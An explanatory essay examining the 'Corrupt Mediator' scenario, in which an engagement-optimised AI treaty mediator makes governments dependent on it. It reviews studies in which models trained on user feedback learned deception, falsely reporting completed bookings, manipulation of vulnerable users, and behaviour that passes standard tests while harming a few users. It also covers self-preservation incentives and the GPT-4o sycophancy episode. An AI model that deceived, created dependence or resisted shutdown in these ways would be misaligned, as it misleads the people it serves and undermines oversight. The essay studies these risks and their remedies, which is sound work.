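# Could engagement-optimised AI weaken government institutions and international relations?

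## The scenario and the claims inside it

The Corrupt Mediator is a short fictional scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) in diplomacy. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in June 2023 in a paper that classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. In the scenario, a company sells a product that helps governments negotiate and trains it to increase its own use. The governments that rely on it slowly become worse at dealing with one another. People already worry that social media holds individuals' attention at their expense. Critch and Russell apply that worry to foreign affairs, where the harm would fall on institutions and on relations between states.

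### The Corrupt Mediator and its companion stories

A new company, Mediation.AI, releases software that helps large institutions settle conflicts when their negotiations produce more text than their staff can handle. Many neighbouring states and jurisdictions start using it to negotiate laws and treaties. The company has programmed the software to learn whatever strategies raise user engagement, assuming that a heavily used tool must be doing its job. The software learns to settle an endless series of short-term disputes. Each settlement relieves the officials involved, but the agreements between their governments grow steadily more complex, and the governments increasingly need the software to handle their foreign affairs. International trade goes into a long, gradual decline that no single country can negotiate its way out of. Wars become more frequent because states have less reason to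 cooperate.

The original is six sentences long. Critch and Russell name no countries, give no dates and do not explain how complex agreements would reduce trade.

The paper pairs the story with another, the Cynical Email Helper, in which the same fault harms individuals. A technology company with over a billion users offers an assistant that drafts email replies and privately explains each draft to the user. When Julia invites the user to a party, the assistant suggests arriving an hour late and adds that there is no need to mention the earlier appointment with Kevin, since Julia might be jealous. The assistant counts every draft the user sends as a success, and nervous users send more of its drafts, so it learns to make people nervous. After some years, a large part of the population has become distrustful and quick to take offence, and the developers wish they had asked users how they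 felt about their email. Andrew Critch (2023) remarked in *TASRA*, the AI Alignment Forum post announcing the paper, that email helpers and corrupt mediators "kinda go together".

In Harmful A/B Testing, a later story in the paper, X-corp runs automated A/B tests to expand its user base. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and keeps the version that scores better on some metric. The tests show that X-corp gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Employees suspect what is happening, and some complain. One of them gets an outside non-profit to audit the company, but the auditors cannot make sense of the testing system, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. They find no fault, and the company carries on as before.

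### What kind of claim the story makes

Critch and Russell's taxonomy sorts AI harms into six types based on accountability, that is, whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Type 1 covers harms for which no single party is accountable. In Type 2 the effect of an AI system is bigger than its makers expected, and in Type 3 it is worse than they expected. Type 4 is wilful indifference, where the makers carry on despite the side effects. Types 5 and 6 cover the use of AI as a weapon, by criminals and by states respectively. Harmful A/B Testing belongs to Type 4. The Corrupt Mediator and the Cynical Email Helper both belong to Type 3, which includes large, well-meant interventions that go wrong, such as a popular product that creates problems and partly solves them for its own users.

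Critch and Russell designed the taxonomy to be exhaustive, so that any societal-scale risk from AI fits somewhere in it. It doesn't show how likely any type of risk is, let alone any one story, and they give neither a probability nor supporting data for the Corrupt Mediator. The story is an illustration, and Critch's post presents the paper as partly an answer to people who had asked for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Critch and Russell still recommend research on AI mediators, because a tool that helped states reach peace treaties could do a great deal of good, even though any given attempt would probably fail.

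### Engagement, proxy, dependence and state capacity

Engagement is how much people use a product. A language-learning app might measure it in consecutive days of practice, and a negotiation tool in sessions, return visits or the share of suggested clauses that officials accept. Platform companies often use the word more narrowly. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) use "engagement" for actions on a single item, such as a click or a comment, and "retention" for the choice to return to the platform. Critch and Russell's usage is broad enough to cover both. A product is engagement-optimised if its developer trains it to raise such a measure, or chooses among versions by that measure, whether or not the extra use benefits the user.

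A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody really wants. A traveller who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using the queue as a proxy for the quality of the cooking. This works well enough until restaurants learn to lengthen their queues by seating people slowly. Engagement can also mislead as a proxy for value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give everyday examples, such as people replying to a post because it has made them angry or watching addictive videos out of temptation.

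How misleading engagement data is depends partly on how long the developer waits before checking it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. After a month these users were more active than other users on most measures, but after two years they were less active. So a company that plans for the long term has some commercial reason to avoid low-quality content. That reason is weaker when customers cannot leave, as with the governments in the Corrupt Mediator.

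Asking users whether they are happy would not help much either. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats satisfaction as an imperfect proxy for users' interests, and finds a true conflict of interest where developers optimise for engagement tied to retention or revenue. In the Corrupt Mediator, even satisfaction scores would look excellent, because the officials surveyed would be the ones whose disputes the tool had just settled. The question the email developers wish they had asked would have caught their problem, but putting it to treaty negotiators would not reveal the harm to their governments.

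Dependence is reliance that someone can't end without difficulty or loss, which differs from frequent use. Someone in a village without a bus may drive only twice a week and still depend on the car, while a daily driver who lives beside a railway line could take the train instead. Some researchers use the word differently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which concerns software engineers, uses "dependence" for the adoption of a useful tool into daily routine and "addiction" only for compulsive use that continues despite bad consequences.

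Dependence is also difficult to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, yet they did not score as dependent on existing scales, which draw largely on clinical ideas of addiction. Respondents understood dependence as a combination of constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over, and they associated it with a feeling that their own abilities were weakening.

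State capacity is a government's ability to decide, negotiate, carry out and check its policies with people and knowledge it controls. A town council without an engineer can still sign a valid contract for a bridge, but it has to take the contractor's word that the bridge is sound. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) makes a similar distinction between the right to decide and the capacity to process the information behind a decision. Chinese emperors kept the right to decide, while the officials who routed and drafted their documents acquired much of the practical power. Niu argues that AI systems which retrieve, rank and draft documents could come to occupy the same position in a modern administration.

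### The six claims

For the Corrupt Mediator story to come true as Critch and Russell tell it, six things have to happen:

1. The developer optimises the system for engagement.
2. The system learns to create need for itself, which Critch and Russell call racketeering.
3. Officials come to depend on the system.
4. Agreements between governments grow more complex.
5. Governments lose the capacity to negotiate without the system.
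6. Trade and peace suffer, and no state can get out on its own.

A chain like this is less probable than it feels. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) states that the probability of two things both being true cannot exceed the probability of either one. If each of the six claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the whole story would have a chance of about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure would be under 2 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic; nobody has estimated the real ones. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a forecasting experiment about a break in diplomatic relations and concludes that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable.

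The rule applies to the complete story, but parts of it could come true without the rest. Officials might well come to depend on a mediator whose developer had trained it purely to be useful. Claims 3 and 5 could then hold even though claims 1 and 2 were false. A government whose officials had forgotten how to negotiate would have a serious problem even if no war followed.

### What would count as evidence

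The best evidence on claim 1 is a developer's own account of what it trains for, and such an account exists for one kind of product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and states that these models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight models tested after the public launch raised engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8 per cent in engagement breadth and 19.4 per cent in engagement depth. This shows that a large developer has done what claim 1 describes. But the paper contrasts these social characters with assistants that people use for practical work, and a treaty tool would be much closer to those assistants.

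Less direct evidence needs careful reading because "the company maximises engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four: engagement can be a target for the whole company, a team goal over six to twelve months, a criterion in the one- or two-week experiments that inform a launch, or a term in the formula that ranks content. A vendor that promotes its daily user numbers to investors has shown only that it has a company-wide target, which it might meet by hiring more salespeople. Claim 1 requires that engagement shape the system itself, through training or through the choice between versions. Records showing that a vendor rewarded its model for something else, such as agreements that still worked some years later, would count against the claim.

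Heavy use is not evidence for claim 2, since good tools attract heavy use too. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model, one on engagement and the other on a measure of user benefit, and compare how much new work each creates for its users. If the engagement-trained copy kept drafting clauses that needed clarifying a month later, that would support the claim. If users of both copies had fewer disputes to bring back over time, that would count against it.

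The mismatch that Milton and colleagues found makes questionnaires a doubtful way to test claim 3. Observing what happens when officials lose the tool, through an outage, a price rise or the end of a contract, would be more informative. Officials who return to their old methods within a week, with little disruption, were frequent users, while those whose talks stop until the service returns were dependent on it.

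Claim 4 is the easiest to check, because researchers can count the pages, exceptions and cross-references in treaties. They can compare agreements that governments reached using the tool with similar ones from the same years that people negotiated unaided, since treaties may be getting longer for other reasons. A longer agreement isn't necessarily worse, because it can settle questions that a short one leaves open. It would also help to know whether disputes over interpretation rise afterwards and whether the officials responsible can still explain what their government has promised.

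Claim 5 is about organisations, while claim 3 is about the people in them. A foreign ministry could have a hundred officials who depend on AI and still keep its capacity if it also kept a unit able to run a negotiation without AI. An exercise that required the ministry to negotiate without AI would be good evidence of whether it still could. Niu suggests some outward signs of lost capacity: officials can no longer trace the evidence behind a recommendation, they see fewer options when they decide, and they have weaker means of contesting what the system proposes.

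A lack of public scandals would be poor evidence against claim 5. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly visible AI failures. Niu reads this as a sign that such administrations absorb failures internally. The same pattern would appear if well-run states had fewer failures, so the finding is suggestive at most.

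Claim 6 is the hardest to test. It would be supported if trade fell, or armed disputes rose, among states that used the mediator compared with similar states that did not. But wars are rare, and trade falls for many reasons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario with no mediator in which automation makes each country more self-sufficient, so each treats its relations with the others as expendable, trade declines, and states prepare for war. Less trade and more conflict would fit that scenario and the Corrupt Mediator equally well. The part of claim 6 about being unable to leave is easier to refute, since one state that gave up the software by itself and did no worse would be enough.

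## How training for engagement can teach a system to create demand for itself

In the Corrupt Mediator story, the developer rewards the software for being used, and the software can increase its future use by leaving officials with more problems, though nobody instructs it to make governments need it. Whether a real system would learn to do this depends on what its developer measures, over how long a period, and how the measurements feed back into the system.

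### An objective without benefit in it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Suppose a vendor trains a treaty mediator this way and uses engagement as the reward. If u₀ is the amount of use this month, u₁ the amount next month and so on, the training pushes the system towards behaviour that maximises

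J = E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …]

E stands for expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future use gets. At 0.9, a session next month counts nine-tenths as much as one today. At 0, only the current month counts.

Use in any month depends on the state of affairs that month, including how many disputes are open, how well officials know their own treaties, and what the other side expects of them. That state depends on the previous month's state and on what the system did that month. The system's actions therefore affect u₁, u₂ and all later terms by changing what the users need. J does not include the benefit to the governments, so two mediators that produce the same amount of use get the same score, even if one did it by settling hard cases and the other by causing new ones.

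*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses such set-ups with causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's decisions, its surroundings and its reward affect one another. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. One diagram shows a content recommender that maximises its total reward over time. Such a path runs through the user's future state, so the recommender has an incentive to change the user.

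An incentive in this sense is a property of the training set-up, and the system may never act on it. There may be too little data or training, or the system may learn a strategy that is adequate but not the best. Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive depends on how much power the system has over people and on how far into the future the training counts rewards, since no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step. A mediator that only translates documents would have far less scope to influence people than one that drafts the clauses.

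### Deception, racketeering and self-preservation

Critch and Russell name three kinds of behaviour that can result. One is deception, which can arise when user feedback alone defines the system's objective, because the system may score well partly by tricking users into thinking it is more helpful than it is. For example, an AI mediator might report that both sides have accepted a clause when one side has only agreed to discuss it.

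A system whose training objective increases with engagement can learn racketeering, which means creating new problems for its users that make them rely on it more. Critch and Russell mention two ways to do this: debilitating the user and raising other people's expectations of the user. An AI mediator would debilitate a ministry if its summaries were so convenient that nobody there read the treaties any more. It would raise expectations if it answered every query from the other government within the hour, with forty pages of analysis, because a ministry without the software could not then keep up. An ordinary racketeer knows that he is selling protection against damage he would cause himself, but an AI system could learn the same behaviour without knowing this if its training rewarded it.

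Self-preservation here means preventing the user from turning the system off. Shutdown sets every later u in the formula to zero, so anything that makes shutdown less likely raises J, whether or not the system has a wish to survive. Critch and Russell expect self-preservation to work through the other two behaviours. For example, a ministry will keep a tool if it wrongly believes the tool is working or if it can't manage without it.

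### Durable settlements and quick patches

Take two governments that have two new disputes a year. Their mediator can settle a dispute durably, which takes 10 sessions and ends the matter. It can also patch the dispute in 6 sessions, leaving ambiguities that cause r new disputes on average. If the mediator patches those as well, each of them causes r more, and the sessions that follow from one original dispute add up to

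6 + 6r + 6r² + 6r³ + … = 6/(1 − r)

provided that r is below 1. (At 1 or above, the disputes never die out.) With r = 0.8 the sum is 30 sessions, so the two governments hold 60 sessions a year instead of the 20 they would need for durable settlements. Patching produces more total use whenever 6/(1 − r) is greater than 10, which means whenever r exceeds 0.4.

Which method wins depends on what the developer counts:

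| What the developer counts | Durable settlement | Quick patch (r = 0.8) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions within one dispute | 10 | 6 | Durable |
| The same, plus the first round of new disputes | 10 | 10.8 | Patch |
| All sessions that follow from one original dispute | 10 | 30 | Patch |
| All sessions in a year, once the pattern has built up | 20 | 60 | Patch |
| Officials' average rating out of 5 when a dispute closes (invented figures) | 4.2 | 4.6 | Patch |

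At r = 0.8, training favours patching even if it counts only one round of new disputes. Discounting later rounds reduces the reward for patching. If γ is the weight on each further round, the total for patching becomes 6/(1 − γr), and patching scores higher than durable settlement only when γr exceeds 0.4. With r = 0.8, a developer who gives each new round less than half the weight of the one before would end up with a mediator that settles disputes durably.

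Ratings work differently from session counts. Patching a dispute takes less time and requires fewer concessions than resolving it, so officials may well rate a patch more highly on the day. If they do, changing the time horizon won't correct the error, because patching has the higher average rating whether it is measured over one dispute or a hundred.

The extra use also takes time to appear. If each round of new disputes arrives a year after the last, patching produces 12 sessions in the first year, 21.6 in the second and about 29 in the third. Its running total passes that of durable settlement only in the third year, by roughly 63 sessions to 60. These figures assume that the governments keep using the tool. A ministry that noticed the same quarrel coming back could drop it, and the vendor would lose every later session. Racketeering increases use only if customers fail to connect the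 new disputes with the old settlements, or can't leave when they do.

### How a system could come to patch

**Reinforcement learning on later use** fits the formula most closely. The vendor records which settlements led to more sessions months later and rewards the system for those. The system does not need to understand treaties or foresee quarrels. Critch and Russell point out that even model-free learning, which works from past results without an internal picture of the world, can control features of its surroundings that it never observes directly. But the signal would be weak, because a dispute can have many causes and a pair of governments with two disputes a year supplies very few examples.

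Simulation could make up for the shortage. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that developers could use simulated rewards to optimise for addictive behaviour, and gives this as the reason its own method targets long-term satisfaction.

**Short-term ratings** can produce the same result without any planning ahead. The system learns to please the official on the day, patches happen to do that, and nobody measures the new disputes they cause. Ratings of this kind can distort a product, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. This route requires the least advanced technology. It also differs from the Corrupt Mediator story because the vendor may sincerely be training for satisfaction rather than engagement.

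**A/B selection** doesn't require planning by the model either. Suppose one of two versions of a mediator leaves slightly more terms undefined. If the developer keeps whichever version people use more, and repeats this over many releases, the product can drift towards vague drafting without anyone choosing it. Social media companies can end up promoting angry posts in a similar way when they rank posts for engagement.

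This kind of selection would work poorly on treaty software. With the yearly delays above, a twelve-month test would correctly reject patching, and a test as short as Meta's on its AI characters would detect only disputes that came back within days. A vendor with thirty client governments also cannot divide them into groups of thousands. It could divide up individual officials instead, but then the two sides of one negotiation might be using different versions. The danger is more likely to be indirect, because a vendor might build its mediator on a general model whose habits consumer tests had already shaped.

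### Experiments on training for feedback and engagement

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, tested engagement as a target on live users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. A language model wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a second, smaller model chose which one the user saw. The researchers trained the second model on logs of past chats to predict what users would do next. Over thirty days, they compared chatbots using several versions of this model with a chatbot that had no second model.

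The version that predicted whether users would carry on talking lengthened conversations most, by 23.6 per cent, but raised the share of users who came back on day 30 by only 12.1 per cent. The version that predicted whether users would accept a reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 3.6 per cent but raised retention by 24.7 per cent. A version that predicted both raised retention by 30.3 per cent.

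The results show that selecting for engagement works on real people, even when the selection happens one reply at a time and nothing in the system plans ahead. They do not show that it harms users, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure well-being, and people may have come back because the characters had become more entertaining. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar gap between conversation length and retention among users of Zo, an earlier social chatbot. People who had very long sessions tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a vendor training for engagement still has to choose between conflicting measures of it.

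The clearest early evidence of harm comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users played by other language models and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations with the strongest thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in simulated users who wanted encouragement. When it acted as a booking agent and the booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the customer out of the trip.

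Williams, Carroll and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users would not reward harmful advice. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An AI mediator with the same fault could behave well in every demonstration but still give harmful advice to the one delegation that rewarded it.

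One of their settings comes close to the structure of J. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, acts on the answer, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly if the experience was pleasant. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead and so improved its ratings one exchange later. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and the models did no significantly greater harm than those trained over one or two steps.

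Competition between sellers produces a related effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested pairs of sales pitches, election statements and social media posts on 20 simulated people, then trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the messages those people preferred. Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. In the best-known result, the win rate of Qwen's social media posts rose by 7.5 percentage points and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

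The pattern has exceptions. Llama's posts also won more often after training, yet their disinformation rate fell from 7.8 per cent to between 5.5 and 6.6 per cent, depending on the training method. In sales, one version of Qwen made more false claims but gained almost nothing. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

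In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied when such training goes wrong. They adapted three settings from Williams, Carroll and colleagues, trained 11 models of different sizes on an equal mix of vulnerable and sensible users, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable ones. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In general advice and political questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Changing the general advice setting so that the model played a therapist removed the positive correlation.

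Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection in the therapy setting to earlier safety training. Their method reinforces only replies that the model already tends to produce, and a safety-trained model rarely produces openly harmful ones. Two models of the same size without safety training did badly. Safety training would probably do little to prevent patching. A reply that recommends smoking to an aspiring fashion model is plainly harmful, but a vague clause that both delegations are happy to sign looks like good mediation, so safety training would not teach the mediator to avoid it.

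The experiment closest to negotiation tested persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models prosecute historical cases from London's Old Bailey before a simulated juror and rewarded them for shifting the juror's belief towards guilt. With a stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Wei and colleagues checked for 11 improper strategies, including "Creating Dependency". The strategies that grew most were false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change belief. Wei and colleagues do not single out dependency, but a model had little to gain from making the juror rely on it, because each case lasted only three turns and the juror never came back.

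None of these experiments shows a model learning to create new disputes between two parties. They were not well suited to show it, because they reward a reply, a sale or a short conversation and mostly involve one user at a time. A direct test would have a model mediate between two simulated governments for dozens of rounds, carry the treaty text over from each round to the next, and reward the model for the total number of sessions. Experimenters could lengthen the horizon step by step. If the worked example is right, the model should switch from durable settlements to patches once the horizon includes enough of the disputes that patches cause.

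However, simulated governments would be a weak stand-in for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated chatbot users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. The simulated users also started out highly sycophantic and became more so, which suggests that simulated conversations may drift further from real ones the longer they run. Simulation may therefore be least reliable for studying long-run behaviour such as racketeering.

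### Other training targets and their limits

Critch and Russell suggest that developers could reduce the problem by designing the system to play an assistance game, a two-player game in which an AI system tries to serve a person's preferences. The system starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from the person's behaviour. A mediator designed this way would treat the time officials spend in talks as a drawback. It would therefore favour a durable settlement, which takes 10 sessions, over a patch, which eventually takes 30. Deception would also become a poor strategy, because misleading the officials would distort the mediator's evidence about what they want.

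The weak point of an assistance game is how the system infers preferences from behaviour. If the developer has assumed that choices reflect considered interests, and officials accept one patch after another, the system will infer that their governments want more patches. Critch and Russell accept that assistance games can malfunction when the developer misspecifies them. They also argue that a two-player game is too small for a product meant to benefit society, and that at least four players are needed: the system, its creators, its users and everyone else. A system mediating a treaty has two governments as users, and a tired negotiator in either government may want a quick result that the ministry will regret.

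An AI system can also change the preferences of the people who use it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this, allowing people to judge the same event differently after the system has influenced them. It compares eight plausible definitions of alignment and finds that each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. If officials used an AI system to mediate treaties, judging its agreements by their earlier standards would ignore anything they had since learned, while judging by their current standards would reward the system for having lowered them.

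Ratings given on the day are hasty, so the vendor could ask officials a year later whether the settlement had held and whether they would sign it again knowing what had followed. Waiting can reverse a verdict, as it did in the Facebook feed experiment. But a vendor that waits a year for each rating learns slowly. By then the negotiators may have moved to other posts, and an election or a bad harvest may have reopened the quarrel for reasons unrelated to the drafting. The officials answering may also depend on the mediator's own summary of what happened.

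Another remedy is to measure benefit separately and include it in the objective. In the example, one patched dispute leads to 30 sessions and, on average, 4 further disputes. If the vendor deducted c sessions from the score for each further dispute, the patch would score 30 − 4c, and the durable settlement would score higher if c were above 5. The vendor would need to trace those disputes to the settlement that caused them. If it could trace only half of them, the deduction would have to exceed 10 sessions per traced dispute.

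Wei, Desai and colleagues tested penalties like these by deducting points for each improper strategy that an auditing model detected. The average number of such strategies fell by more than half. With the penalties, persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, whereas training on belief change alone had raised it by three-quarters in one model and more than doubled it in the other. The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. Models taught to recognise invented evidence became nearly perfect at spotting it but kept using improper strategies almost as often as before.

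Penalties and filters can also redirect a behaviour without ending it. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped falsely claiming that it had completed bookings and learned to steer customers away from booking. Similarly, if a vendor penalised an AI mediator for new disputes, the mediator might prolong existing ones instead.

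Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a more basic change, removing the incentive or hiding it from the system. A developer removes it by limiting what the system can affect or by penalising influence on people. Hiding it means training the system as though its actions had no effect on the user's later state. For the mediator, this could mean counting only the sessions within one dispute. Patching would then count for 6 sessions and a settlement for 10, but the mediator would still gain by stretching the settlement to 15.

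The vendor's decisions can bring the incentive back. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* applies three responses from the law on conflicts of interest to AI developers: eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or cease. Removing engagement from the training reward would not eliminate the conflict if managers still chose between versions by total annual use. A/B selection could then favour the version that patches, even though its training never rewarded patching.

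## What today's assistants are trained for and how users come to depend on them

OpenAI's published accounts show that it trains ChatGPT on a mixture of signals, none of which it describes as time spent or usage, and then considers usage when deciding which version to release. That puts ChatGPT somewhere between the Corrupt Mediator, whose makers trained it on engagement alone, and a tool whose makers ignore engagement. There is less evidence on whether people depend on such assistants, as claim 3 requires of officials.

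### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. If a new version passes internal checks, OpenAI gives it to a small group of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

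Usage patterns are a form of engagement, so claim 1 is partly true of ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives usage patterns relative to the other results.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI made a commitment about time, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," which does not cover return visits.

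The time people spend with an assistant and how often they return do not always rise together. In the Chai Research experiment, the version that lengthened conversations the most was not the one that brought the most people back. A company could therefore keep a promise about time and still select its product for bringing people back. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, counts both measures as engagement and says that neither necessarily matches being helpful, since the most useful exchange may be a short one.

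According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A company-wide target is weaker evidence for claim 1 than a training reward would be.

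Anthropic's models also learn partly from people's ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study with two Anthropic researchers among its four authors, describes the usual method of preference training. A developer collects people's preferences between answers, trains a second model to predict them, and uses that model's predictions as the reward. Developers now add other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central. Most of that feedback records what people like at the time. Neither company has described training its assistant directly on engagement, as Meta has with its AI characters.

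### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update shows how ratings and A/B tests can go wrong together. In April 2025 the company combined several changes to GPT-4o that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

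OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably increased sycophancy further, since users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to increase it.

The checks before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without live users, generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it.

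OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

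OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned, in some cases, an earlier trial with volunteers. OpenAI said that by August it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness.

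According to The Decoder's summary, a version known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests because its users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's account leaves this out but is compatible with it, since the company lists usage patterns among its A/B measures and admits that it overrode the testers' doubts. If the summary is right, a leading developer released a worse version of a general assistant partly because it raised engagement, over the objections of its own staff.

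The effects of this kind of selection can add up over many updates. The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts five announced updates affecting ChatGPT in October 2025 alone.

The episode also shows that the danger is smaller when a fault is easy to spot. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because anyone who read a few answers could see what was wrong. But an ambiguous treaty clause might cause no trouble until the negotiators had moved to other posts. OpenAI's account also gives no sign that the model had learned to create new problems for its users, which claim 2 requires it to do.

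### How advertising and pricing change the incentive

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions and the Business and Enterprise plans would stay ad-free. The company promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and that the system selects ads partly by the context and intent of the current conversation.

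Advertising can make an extra message profitable for the developer. Under a flat subscription, each further message uses computing power and brings in no immediate revenue. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that a leaked sales presentation offered ad space from $15 per thousand views, or 1.5 cents a view. At that price, the developer makes money on any answer that carries one ad and costs less than 1.5 cents to produce, and it makes money again if the answer prompts another question.

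Payment by the click makes a short conversation that ends in a purchase worth more than a long one without a click, but it still ties revenue to what users do. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that people on the free tier can opt out of ads if they accept a lower daily usage allowance.

A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought OpenAI's promise about time spent would be harder to keep than its promises about answers and personal data. Anthropic likewise argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company introduces them, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it competes with OpenAI and presents its own product as free of ads. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that ad revenue plays a part in training ChatGPT.

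A government would be more likely to buy an assistant as an organisation does. Vendors commonly charge organisations per seat (a fee for each person with an account), per token (a fee for each fragment of text that the model reads or writes) or through a fixed contract. Each gives the vendor a different reason to want more use:

| How the customer pays | What one more session brings the vendor | Main commercial reason to want more use |
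|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Another chance of a view or click | Each session can earn money |
| Personal subscription | Nothing at once, and some computing cost | Regular users renew |
| Per seat | Nothing at once, and some computing cost | More staff ask for accounts |
| Per token | A fee for all the text processed | Longer and more numerous documents earn more |
| Fixed contract | Nothing at once, and some computing cost | A customer that relies on the tool renews |

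In the earlier example of two governments with two disputes a year, durable settlements needed 20 sessions a year and quick patches eventually led to 60. A vendor that charged per token would earn roughly three times as much from patching, if sessions were similar in length. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor would have three times the computing costs for the same fee. A ministry could therefore remove much of the motive for racketeering by paying a fixed price. It would still be in a weak position at renewal if its staff could no longer manage without the tool.

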